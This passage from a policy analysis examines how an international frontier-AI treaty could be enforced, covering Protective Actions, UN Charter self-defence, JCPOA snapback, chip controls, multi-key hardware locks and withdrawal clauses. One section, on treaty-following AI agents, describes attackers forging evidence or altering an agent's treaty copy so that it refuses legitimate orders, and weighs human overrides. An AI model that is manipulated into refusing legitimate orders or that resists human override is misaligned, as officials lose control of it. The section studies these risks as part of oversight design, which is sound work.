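- The acting state must reduce harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not seek to annex territory or change the government.
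- It must publish a statement that explains the action, identifies the targets and sets conditions for stopping. It may delay the statement for security reasons.
- The Council reviews every action afterwards, and can impose the remedies in the table above if it finds that the action broke these rules.

The speed of AI training would weaken the last-resort rule. A forbidden training run can finish within days, but sanctions take months to have much effect, so an accuser could claim in almost every case that there was too little time for sanctions to work.

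The later review has a more basic flaw, because the Council conducts it by consensus. After an American cyberattack on the data centre, the United States could block a finding that the attack was unjustified, and China could block the opposite finding. The review would end without a result, whatever the inspectors found.

This would also leave China's right to respond unclear. Parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions, but the Council could not agree whether this one was measured. China could retaliate, claiming that the promise did not cover the attack, and the United States could call the retaliation a new violation.

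The acting state would also largely control when the action ended. It must stop if the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, but a Council member could veto that certification. It must also stop once the surrender or destruction of the hardware is verified, although the article does not specify who verifies this. Otherwise, the action ends when the acting state decides that the threat has gone.

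Smaller states would have fewer of these advantages. If Brazil sabotaged a Chinese data centre, the United States and China could jointly condemn it and demand its chips. Brazil could complain if the United States sabotaged one of its data centres, but the United States could block the finding.

Scher and colleagues argue that states will use force against a threat this serious whatever a treaty says. They prefer to make the danger of force explicit because a clear threat deters cheating and a written rule can limit the use of force. The first part of this argument is plausible. But limits are worth much less if the state they bind can block any finding that it broke them.

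*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's call in *Time* for governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", but questions whether an agreement needs military enforcement. It argues that the prospect of war may be enough once leaders understand how dangerous an arms race would be. That prospect would restrain leaders only if they expected others to detect a violation. It would also restrain the accuser, since the United States would be much more reluctant to bomb a data centre in China, which has nuclear weapons, than one in Brazil.

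An AI treaty could allow force as a last resort without letting the accusing state judge its own case. It could require that state to request an inspection and an interim order before using force, and let arbitrators review any use of force within days. A state might still strike without following these steps, but other governments would have a neutral account of whether the strike was justified.

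### Self-defence under the UN Charter

Article XII bases Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. The draft claims that the scale and speed of the threat from superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. Most international lawyers would reject that claim as stated.

The Charter generally forbids states to use force against each other. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and requires states to report such action to the Security Council immediately. Some lawyers read this literally. Many others accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces in American waters destroyed a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that self-defence required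 an "instant, overwhelming" need that left no time for deliberation.

A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General took the same middle position in 2004. It accepted force against an imminent attack, but concluded that a state facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council. In 2005 the ICJ held that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits.

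Exceeding the draft's training limit would break the treaty, but it would not be an armed attack or show that one was imminent. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect AI systems to be dangerous. The run in the western China example would use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as they estimate for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released to the public in 2025.

The best argument for treating a threat from frontier AI as imminent is that waiting might remove the last chance to act. American and British officials have argued, especially about terrorist attacks, that imminence depends partly on whether there will be another chance. A state with strong evidence that a rival was about to activate an uncontrollable system could make a serious case on this basis. But it would have to treat a possible accident as an armed attack, which would stretch Article 51 of the UN Charter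 further than most governments have accepted.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. These cases show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that the attacks were legal. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. But few governments objected when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007.

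Parties to an AI agreement might instead argue that each of them consented to Protective Actions by joining. This is a stronger argument than self-defence, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent to force years in advance. If a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. The parties' consent also would not justify an attack on a state that had never joined.

The history of Cyprus is also discouraging. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each "take action" alone to restore the island's constitutional order if they could not agree on a joint response. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a Greek-backed coup, and its troops are still there. The three governments had not agreed on what "action" meant.

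### How snapback gets round a veto

A treaty can make self-help less likely by ensuring that a deadlock still leads to some penalty. *Snapback* does this by restoring sanctions automatically unless a vote keeps them lifted. The best-known example is in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran agreed in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions.

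The Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. The negotiators therefore combined a dispute procedure in the deal with an unusual voting rule in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. If the participants did not extend any deadline, a complaint could run as follows:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A participant complains to the Joint Commission, where all the participants, including Iran, have seats. |
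| 15 | If they have not settled the matter, it can go to their foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both, for another 15 days. |
| 30 | The Joint Commission has five days to consider the board's opinion, which is not binding. |
| 35 | A complaining state that is still dissatisfied may notify the Security Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance". |
| 45 | If no Council member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's President must propose one. |
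| 65 | If the Council has not adopted that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time. |

The wording of the resolution reverses the effect of the veto. The Council votes on whether to *continue* lifting the sanctions, so Britain, for example, could restore them with a veto. Russia could not prevent this, because its veto cannot make the Council adopt a resolution. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank that campaigned against the nuclear deal, described this effect before anyone had tried to use the procedure.

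Germany could start the process but had no veto. To block the resolution, Germany would have needed a permanent member to veto it, or enough members to keep it below the nine votes required for adoption.

Resolution 2231 requires only that the complaining state believe Iran broke the deal, not that anyone establish it. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reported that the Council reimposed sanctions "after determining" that Iran had failed to meet its obligations, but the Council made no such finding. Because snapback does not require agreement on guilt, the accused state has no judgment to appeal.

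### The Iran sanctions dispute

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the United States was the first to try the procedure, in August 2020. It had left the nuclear deal two years earlier. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant and gave it "a fixed right to initiate snapback". It claimed that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change its rights under the resolution.

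Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected. Indonesia, which held the presidency, was supposed to perform the next step automatically, but it decided that the trigger was invalid and refused to take the matter further. No resolution came to a vote. The United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government applied them.

Britain, France and Germany started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 because Iran was exceeding its nuclear limits. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the participants extended the first stage on 23 January and then indefinitely on 4 February. The procedure had still not produced a result when the three governments returned to it in the summer of 2025.

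The right to restore UN sanctions on Iran was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so France, Germany and the United Kingdom had to notify the Security Council by 18 September to leave time for the 30-day process. They did so on 28 August. On 19 September, South Korea, as the Council's President, called a vote on the required resolution, which would have kept the sanctions lifted. Its text, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, restates the rule that a draft must be put forward if no member proposes one within ten days. Four members voted for the resolution, nine voted against and two abstained, so no veto was needed to defeat it.

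A Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay failed on 26 September. The 30-day period ended the next day, and the UN's staff notified governments that the old sanctions applied again.

The dispute over whether they really did is set out in the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). Iran, Russia and China made three main arguments:

- *The procedure was incomplete.* Russia claimed that the Joint Commission had never decided to start the dispute procedure. In a letter published by the United Nations (2025), it argued that snapback had to begin with a referral under the nuclear deal. The Europeans replied that they had started the procedure on 14 January 2020, as the deal's coordinator confirmed that day.
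- *The Europeans had broken the deal themselves.* Iran and Russia argued that this cost them the right to use snapback. The Europeans replied that they had met the conditions in the resolution.
- *The resolution had expired.* On 18 October, China, Iran and Russia declared that all its provisions had ended. The Europeans replied that snapback had already taken effect, and the resolution prevents its own expiry in that case.

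The Europeans have the better argument about procedure. Resolution 2231 "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute procedure, but makes snapback depend on a notification to the Security Council. Requiring the Joint Commission's approval would also have let Iran block a complaint against itself. Iran's argument about the Europeans' own conduct is harder to dismiss, because in 2020 the same three governments told the United States that it could not leave the deal and still use its procedures. They had not left the deal themselves, but Iran accused them of failing to deliver promised trade benefits.

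No court or arbitrator had authority to settle these questions. The European Union reimposed its own sanctions within two days, while Russia and China treated the notification as void. Russia also said there was no basis for reviving the committee that had supervised the sanctions. Both sides repeated their positions in letters to the UN in November and December. Snapback had prevented a veto over the decision, but it could not force governments that rejected the decision to carry it out.

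The threat of snapback also failed to keep Iran within its limits. By November 2025, inspectors had found that Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent, and had accumulated nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile. After the June bombing, they no longer knew the state of the stockpile. Iran had declared in 2015 that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal, so an accuser that used snapback risked ending the restrictions it was trying to enforce.

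### Snapback in an AI agreement

No published draft of an international AI agreement appears to contain a snapback clause. The closest equivalent is Aarne and Petrie's chip scheme, in which computing permission expires unless governments renew it. As with snapback, a restriction takes effect when governments fail to agree.

A treaty could list penalties in advance, such as bans on selling advanced chips to a violator or renting it computing power abroad. These would stay suspended while a state complied. A complaint would start a short countdown, after which the penalties would take effect unless the Council had voted to keep them suspended.

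Under MIRI's two-member Council, such a clause would give the accuser too much power. If the United States complained about China, the Council would need American consent to keep the penalties suspended, so the United States could impose them by objecting. China could do the same to the United States. A country outside the Council, such as Brazil, could start the countdown against either, but the penalties would take effect only if at least one Council member supported Brazil.

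The countdown should therefore start with an inspectors' report or an arbitrators' ruling, not an accusation. The penalties would then begin unless the United States and China both voted to suspend them, so China could not block penalties against itself and the United States could not punish China on suspicion alone. The treaty should also name a body to decide whether the countdown had started properly. Otherwise, states could repeat the argument they had over Iran.

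The Iranian timetable would be far too slow to stop a training run. In 65 days, ten thousand H100s could perform about 22 times as many operations as the MIRI draft allows for one run. An interim order can address a run while it is under way, whereas snapback is better suited to punishing a completed violation.

### Access to markets and chips

Governments can also apply pressure without first proving a violation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI regulation met a common safety standard. Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. A certified country that ignored these bans could lose its certification.

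Certifying whole countries makes enforcement easier, because a customs officer can easily see which country exported a car but cannot tell whether the company used a dangerous model to design it. It also gives companies a reason to press their government for better regulation.

Aviation provides some evidence that limiting market access can enforce standards. In 2021 the American aviation regulator found that Mexico's oversight fell below international standards and lowered its rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its laws and regained its rating in 2023. No tribunal had to order the change, because Mexican airlines wanted access to the American market.

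Certification is less reliable against a powerful country. One of Trager and colleagues' examples to follow is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not add Russia to its blacklist, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. Governments would find it even harder to close their markets to the United States or China over an AI standard.

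The certifying organisation would decide whether a country's laws met the standard, so a refused country would need somewhere to challenge the decision. The country might also bring a WTO case against the import bans, but a government that lost the case could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear appeals. A mistaken refusal would hurt far more people than a mistaken order to one data centre, because it would harm every exporter in the country that used AI. Rivals could exploit this by pressing auditors to fail a competitor. A warning period and partial penalties, as in the Mexican case, would reduce the damage while the country appealed.

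Cutting off *chip supplies* would be quicker because a few firms control them. In MIRI's example, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The American and Dutch governments can restrict exports without anyone's permission. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body must also approve each chip transfer, and either Council member can veto the Body's decisions. The United States could therefore stop a shipment to China without a finding, and China could do the same to a shipment to the United States.

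An embargo does not affect chips a state already has. It works best as a warning before a large project begins, or to stop a violator from replacing older hardware. The exporting government would also decide for itself what the treaty meant and whether the other side had broken it. The buyer would lose months of deliveries if that government was wrong, and a government acting in bad faith could present ordinary trade protection as treaty enforcement. An AI treaty could let the exporter suspend deliveries immediately but require it to resume them if arbitrators did not support it within a fixed time.

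### Chips that need several governments' permission

Hardware controls could take effect on existing chips much faster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes enforcement by using chips that deactivate themselves at a set computing limit and by withdrawing licences that the chips need to run. Finke describes the strongest version, in which the parties hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any party can stop that infrastructure by withholding a key.

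Scher and colleagues discuss two similar options they could add to their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Or manufacturers could build locks into new chips that stop them working unless several governments keep renewing permission. A lock is safer than a permanent switch because the governments can reverse a mistake.

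The number of keys determines how easily one government can stop the chips. The following table compares a system that requires both of two keys with one that requires any three of five. It assumes that each government has a 5 per cent chance of accidentally failing to renew. It also assumes that if one key-holder cheats, the cheater always renews and each of the others independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing.

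| | Two keys, both needed | Five keys, any three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals needed to stop the chips | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of stopping them by accident | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| Chance of stopping a cheater | 80% | 82% |
| Chance of stopping a cheater with one loyal ally | Not applicable | 51% |

In this example, five keys almost eliminate accidents and stop a lone cheater about as often as two keys do. The advantage disappears if the cheater has an ally, because the other three governments must then all refuse. Real governments would not decide independently, so the percentages only illustrate the trade-off.

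Under joint control, the engineers who write the chips' software would settle what the treaty means before any judge saw a case, unless governments gave a tribunal the power to order a correction. Suppose a developer again splits a project into ten training runs. The chips would allow the project if the software resets its count after each run, but would stop if it adds related runs together.

A malicious shutdown could be very damaging, since the chips might also be running hospital systems or military logistics. A government might withhold its key to win a trade concession or as the first move in a war, and hackers who stole the keys could also cause a shutdown. A safer design would block only large training runs and leave existing services on, if the hardware could reliably tell them apart. It would also need an emergency tribunal that could order the other governments to restore permission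 within hours.

These controls are not ready to replace inspections. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop hardware that could resist a capable state cheating in secret. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. A state could still use older chips that nobody had found, or remove the lock and risk inspectors noticing.

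### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests building compliance into the AI agents that governments use, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its government's instructions unless following them would break a designated treaty. If officials told it to plan an illegal training run or hide a cluster, it would refuse.

The proposal could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring, because governments might check how each other's agents work instead of following everything they do. But it covers only agents that states deploy, and leaves private companies' agents for later. It also would not stop engineers from starting a training run themselves or using an agent without the safeguard, so governments would still need to verify that no agents without it were in use.

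The proposal describes two ways for agents to interpret treaties. They could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which lawyers consider the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Alternatively, a treaty could contain special rules of interpretation and create an arbitration body or court to settle doubts.

The Vienna rules may not be enough, as the ten training runs show. An American agent might emphasise the treaty's purpose and add the runs together, while a Chinese agent might emphasise the ordinary meaning of "training run" and count them separately. Both would be following the treaty as they understood it. A common tribunal could issue an interpretation for all agents to adopt. But if one government could block the tribunal, each side's agents would keep applying their own reading, possibly thousands of times before the governments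 noticed.

An attacker could also misuse an agent's duty to refuse. The attacker might forge evidence that an order to repair a power grid was part of a forbidden attack, or secretly alter the agent's copy of the treaty. A government would want human officials to be able to overrule the agent in an emergency, but it could use the same power to violate the treaty. The treaty could require officials to report each override to an outside body within hours and keep the records that led to the refusal. That body could then check whether the agent had made a mistake or the government had ordered a violation.

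## Withdrawal, and whether powerful states would accept a process they cannot block

A state that cannot veto the penalties against it can still leave the agreement. Arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal, because governments will not promise to put a treaty above their own security. But if leaving is quick and has few consequences, an accused state can escape a case by giving notice of withdrawal almost as easily as it could with a veto.

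### The right to leave

The usual withdrawal clause lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The state has to give notice and normally has to describe the events, but nobody rules on whether they were extraordinary. Under such a clause, China could cite American chip controls, the United States could cite a Chinese advance in training methods, and either could cite a ruling that had just gone against it.

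| Treaty | Notice | Reason required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | None | Japan in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 3 months | Extraordinary events | North Korea in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States in 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
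| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | 1 year | None | United States in 2019 and 2025 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 1 year | Extraordinary events | Nobody |

Negotiators could leave out a withdrawal clause, as the drafters of the UN Charter did. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may then withdraw only if all the other parties agree, or if it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. In 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN replied that North Korea could not leave without the consent of the other parties, and by 2000 it was again submitting reports under the covenant. Reporting demanded very little of North Korea, so the episode is weak evidence that a great power would stay in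 an AI agreement against its will.

The Vienna Convention also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, if the parties did not foresee it. Finke suggests that this ground might apply if a state outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. The argument would be hard to win, because negotiators have already been warned of that possibility.

North Korea's departure from the NPT is the closest precedent for using withdrawal to avoid an investigation. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites at Yongbyon, and in March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving, and claimed that the withdrawal would take effect the next day because 89 days of the 90-day notice period had already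 passed in 1993.

Many governments rejected that calculation, and the United States still treats North Korea as having violated the treaty. But the NPT does not name anyone to decide whether a withdrawal is valid. Its members have never settled the question, and the chairs of their conferences have held on to the North Korean nameplate to avoid ruling on it. The UN Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal only after the country tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

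An AI agreement should therefore give its arbitrators authority over disputes about withdrawal. A state may also stop complying without withdrawing, as Russia did when it suspended New START even though the treaty has no clause on suspension.

### Four months' notice

Finke recommends that a state be able to leave an AI agreement with four months' notice. The recommendation assumes a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The members would need to be free to resume training before that country overtook them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one frontier data centre was built in about four, so Finke uses the shorter figure.

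Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010. Finke adds that the calculation assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's purchases of chips. If they could track chips well, they would have warning of a newcomer and could set a longer notice period. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the disputes over the American and North Korean exits.

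The reasoning is sound for an honest member worried about an outsider, but not for a dishonest member worried about a ruling. To keep such a member from leaving before it is ruled against, the notice period has to be longer than a case. Under the illustrative arbitration clause, the arbitrators would take office by day 15. If they ruled within 45 days and an appeal took another 35, the case would end around day 95, within Finke's four-month notice period. But a case as slow as the South China Sea arbitration would outlast that period by more than three years.

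A longer notice period would not help much if inspectors left when the notice arrived. In 120 days, ten thousand H100 chips could perform 41 times the computation that the MIRI draft allows for a single run. The treaty should say that monitoring, inspections and interim orders continue until the last day. After that day, the withdrawing state could start a large run with chips it had acquired as a member. Other governments could still cut off its chip supplies or, under the MIRI draft, take Protective Actions against it.

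### Cases that outlive a withdrawal

A state normally cannot end a case by withdrawing after the case has begun. Liechtenstein sued Guatemala at the ICJ in December 1951, and Guatemala's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction expired less than six weeks later. The court ruled in 1953 that the expiry did not affect a case already properly begun.

The same rule has applied to a great power. In July 2018 Iran sued the United States over renewed American sanctions, relying on a 1955 friendship treaty. On 3 October the court ordered the United States to stop sanctions from obstructing imports of medicine and food. The United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty, which required a year's notice. In February 2021, after the treaty had ended, the court ruled that it could still hear Iran's claim.

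These cases protect a complainant who files in time. A treaty can also protect one who files later, by keeping the court's authority over anything the state did while it was a member. Article 58 of the European Convention on Human Rights does this. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 because of its invasion of Ukraine, and the convention stopped binding Russia that September, but Russia remained answerable for what it had done before then. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for the destruction of Flight MH17. Article 58 allowed the court to rule, but Russia had already passed a law refusing to carry out such judgments.

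An AI agreement needs this kind of clause because a government may discover a secret training run only after the state responsible has left. It also needs a rule that stops a state from leaving mid-case and then lawfully doing what the arbitrators were about to forbid. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a withdrawing state that is involved in an armed conflict when its notice period expires remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI treaty could similarly keep a state bound while a complaint against it is pending.

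A rival could abuse that rule by filing repeated complaints to keep a state from leaving the agreement. The extension should therefore apply only to complaints filed before the notice or within a few weeks after it, and should end after perhaps three months even if the case continues.

### Nicaragua v. United States

The United States once tried to escape a case by changing its consent just before the other side filed. The Central Intelligence Agency was arming the Contra rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and in early 1984 it had mines laid in the country's harbours. Nicaragua prepared to go to the ICJ. The United States had accepted the court's general jurisdiction in 1946 and promised six months' notice before ending that acceptance. On 6 April, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN that, with immediate effect, the acceptance no longer covered disputes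 with Central American states. Nicaragua filed its case three days later.

In November the court ruled that it had jurisdiction. The United States had argued that Nicaragua's acceptance contained no notice period, so it did not owe Nicaragua one. The judges replied that the United States had chosen to commit to six months' notice and could not shorten the period when a case was coming. They also found a second basis for jurisdiction in the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship.

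The United States stopped taking part in January 1985. In October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the court's general jurisdiction, and the withdrawal took effect in April 1986. The case continued, and on 27 June 1986 the court found that the United States had violated international law by training and arming the Contras, attacking Nicaraguan facilities and laying the mines. It rejected the American claim to have acted in collective self-defence and held that the United States owed Nicaragua compensation.

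The UN Charter lets a state that has won at the ICJ ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and on 28 October 1986 eleven members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance. Three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. Nicaragua's next government wanted better relations with Washington, and in 1991 it dropped the case before the court set the amount of compensation.

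The notice period worked as intended, keeping the case alive against a state determined to avoid it, but Nicaragua got only a reasoned judgment. The ruling also weakened the court, since the United States has never renewed its general acceptance of its jurisdiction. Anyone who wants an AI agreement to have compulsory jurisdiction has to take that risk seriously, because a tribunal that rules against a great power may lose its authority over that state in all later cases.

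### Do independent judges drive states away?

The American law professors Posner and Yoo (2005) generalise from such cases in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*. They distinguish dependent tribunals, whose members the two states appoint for a single dispute, from independent ones, whose judges serve fixed terms and can hear a case without new consent from the states. An arbitrator who hopes for another appointment has a reason to look for a result both governments can accept. A judge on a fixed term may follow personal convictions or the interests of states outside the case, and the loser may then ignore the judgment or abandon the court.

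Their best evidence comes from the ICJ, which hears some cases that both states agreed to bring and others that one state brought alone. They use Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams's count of ICJ judgments from 1947 to 2003.

| Source of the ICJ's jurisdiction | Disputes | Complied | Did not comply | Not classified | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement after the dispute arose | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 85.7% |
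| Clause in a treaty | 47 | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
| General acceptance of jurisdiction | 30 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the numbers are small. Reclassifying two of the ten cases in the last row would raise its rate from 40 to 60 per cent. There is also a selection problem, which Posner and Yoo acknowledge, because states may agree to go to court together mainly over disputes that neither minds losing, such as the position of a remote border.

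Posner and Yoo's evidence from other tribunals is also uncertain. In the 220 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989 for which they had information, the loser complied 94 per cent of the time. If the losers defied the rulings in all 247 arbitrations for which they had no information, the compliance rate would be 44 per cent. In trade, losing governments complied fully in 54 per cent of cases under the old GATT system from 1980 to 1994, when they could block rulings, and in 73 per cent under the more independent WTO system from 1995 to 2000. Posner and Yoo report that this difference was not statistically significant. They therefore conclude, cautiously, that no evidence shows independent tribunals to be more effective and, more boldly, that independence makes tribunals less effective.

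Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied in the same journal with *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005). They point out that the study leaves out at least fifteen courts, all fairly independent by its own measure. The study also excludes Europe's two main international courts, which are both independent and widely obeyed, because it considers Europe a political community. But the European Court of Human Rights then covered 45 countries, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan. Helfer and Slaughter also cite a different count, of 14 ICJ cases filed since 1987, which found full compliance in nine and partial compliance in five. In that count, cases brought by special agreement had no better compliance than the others.

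They also question one of the main examples of a successful dependent tribunal. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981 after the hostage crisis, dealt with about 3,900 claims and awarded more than $2 billion to American claimants. The money came from Iranian assets that a foreign bank already held for the purpose. Iran had little opportunity to refuse, so the payments are weak evidence of how the judges' appointment affected compliance.

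Helfer and Slaughter also argue that a high compliance rate may only mean that a treaty requires little. Governments create independent courts when they want others to believe a demanding promise. Such a court increases the chance that somebody will detect a violation and call it one, which makes cheating less attractive. Helfer and Slaughter expect this to matter most when a treaty requires large changes in behaviour or protects something all countries share, such as a fish stock. They concede that dependent tribunals may work equally well between two states, because each can punish the other directly.

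An AI agreement between the United States and China fits that concession less well than it might seem to. The obvious way for one to punish the other's forbidden training is to resume its own, which would destroy the agreement and expose every other country to the danger. Threatening this is therefore less useful than threatening a retaliatory tariff. Frontier AI also resembles the shared fish stock, because a tribunal trying to please two governments might overlook the risk to everyone else.

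The ICJ figures give another reason to prefer consent in advance. Special agreements produced 12 judgments that states are known to have obeyed. The two forms of advance consent produced 13, and they also allowed the court to hear cases that one side would have refused. A government hiding a training run would be unlikely to agree to a hearing about it, so a tribunal that depended on special agreements could have a perfect compliance record without hearing the cases that mattered.

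Later events partly support both sides. The United States behaved much as Posner and Yoo would have predicted when it left the WTO's appeals body without judges. But other governments created a substitute instead of returning to the old system, in which governments could block rulings, and this suggests that they valued a judge they could not control.

In 2007 Koremenos reported that about half of a random sample of international agreements contained a provision for settling disputes. Agreements were more likely to include one when the parties had strong incentives to cheat, when they were uncertain about the future, or when a government might later be tempted to abandon its promise. An agreement on frontier AI would meet all three conditions. This is some evidence against the view that governments avoid dispute procedures whenever the stakes are high. The procedures they accept may still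 be weak, however. The United States and the Soviet Union had strong incentives to cheat on arms control, and they still chose commissions that either could block.

### What the United States and China have accepted

The United States has often accepted an outside judge and then withdrawn after losing. In 1979 it sued Iran at the ICJ over the hostages in its Tehran embassy, relying partly on an optional protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. In 2004 Mexico used the same protocol to win a ruling that American courts must review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom the authorities had not properly informed of their consular rights. The United States withdrew from the protocol the following year but stayed in the convention.

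China has more often refused to take part from the start. The People's Republic has never accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and it stayed away from the South China Sea arbitration. In May 2025 it hosted the signing of a convention creating the International Organization for Mediation, a Hong Kong-based body that helps governments settle disputes if both sides consent. But China also belongs to the interim appeal arrangement at the WTO, which the United States has not joined.

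Both governments are thus more willing to face a judge over trade than over security. American negotiators pressed for the WTO to adopt rulings automatically because other governments had been blocking rulings in favour of American exporters. A government that expects to be the accuser has a reason to give up its veto. Washington and Beijing might each reason this way about AI if each feared that the other was secretly training models. But Beijing would see a case about a hidden data centre as more like the South China Sea dispute than a patent dispute, and Washington's response to the Nicaragua judgment suggests that it would be no more willing to tolerate such a case.

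The objection that strong safeguards would keep out the most important states is therefore convincing for a court with power over every dispute, including those about the use of force. It is much less convincing for limited procedures, since both governments have joined the WTO and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which give them no veto over complaints or inspections. Negotiators have several ways to limit what they ask of a great power.

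### Binding findings with political remedies

An AI agreement could let inspectors or arbitrators decide whether a training run exceeded the limit and leave governments to decide what to do about it. The IAEA and the Security Council split these roles for nuclear inspections. China could still veto penalties in the Security Council, so it would risk only embarrassment and measures other governments took on their own, which it would risk anyway without a treaty.

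No published draft treaty divides the decision this way. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues comes closest, because it leaves enforcement to governments.

A finding may depend on a legal question, such as whether ten smaller training runs count as one. The treaty could send that question to arbitrators and apply their answer only to runs that begin afterwards. This has a real drawback, since the developer in the first case would go unpunished. But a government would more readily accept a new reading of the rules if it did not also have to accept a finding of violation.

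### Compulsory jurisdiction for some disputes

Governments often accept a court's jurisdiction over some subjects and exclude others. Helfer and Slaughter treat such exclusions as one of the ordinary ways states control independent judges. An AI agreement could give arbitrators compulsory jurisdiction over training-run measurements, inspector access and refused permissions, and leave disputes about military force to negotiation.

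The drafts contain no such list, but members of the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* could choose a strong procedure for one protocol and a weak one for another.

Excluding disputes over the use of force would remove the kind of case that drove the United States out of the ICJ's general jurisdiction. It would also leave the most dangerous disputes without a ruling. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, arbitrators could not rule on the bombing, but they could still rule on whether the data centre had exceeded the training limit. A finding that it had not would undermine the American justification. An accused state would try to have its case treated as excluded, as China did when it described the Philippine complaint as a dispute about sovereignty. The exclusion should therefore be narrow, and the arbitrators should decide whether it applies.

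### Safeguards that take effect in stages

Governments might accept a strong procedure more readily if it started out weak. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their full agreement in stages, and Finke suggests that a new organisation spend an initial five years working out when the limits on training could be relaxed. Neither proposal is a plan for gradually removing a state's power to block a case.

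There are good precedents for states accepting a process they cannot block. GATT members gave up the power to block the creation of a dispute panel in 1989, and the power to block its report in 1995. When the European Convention on Human Rights took effect in 1953, each state could choose whether to accept its court. A protocol that opened for signature in 1994 made the court compulsory, and by 1998 all forty states then in the convention had ratified it. In both systems, governments had years to watch the procedure work before they gave up control.

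The weakness of this idea is how long it takes. Europe took 45 years, but a frontier AI agreement might face its first serious accusation within months. Any later stage that needed a new treaty could also fail if one government refused to ratify it.

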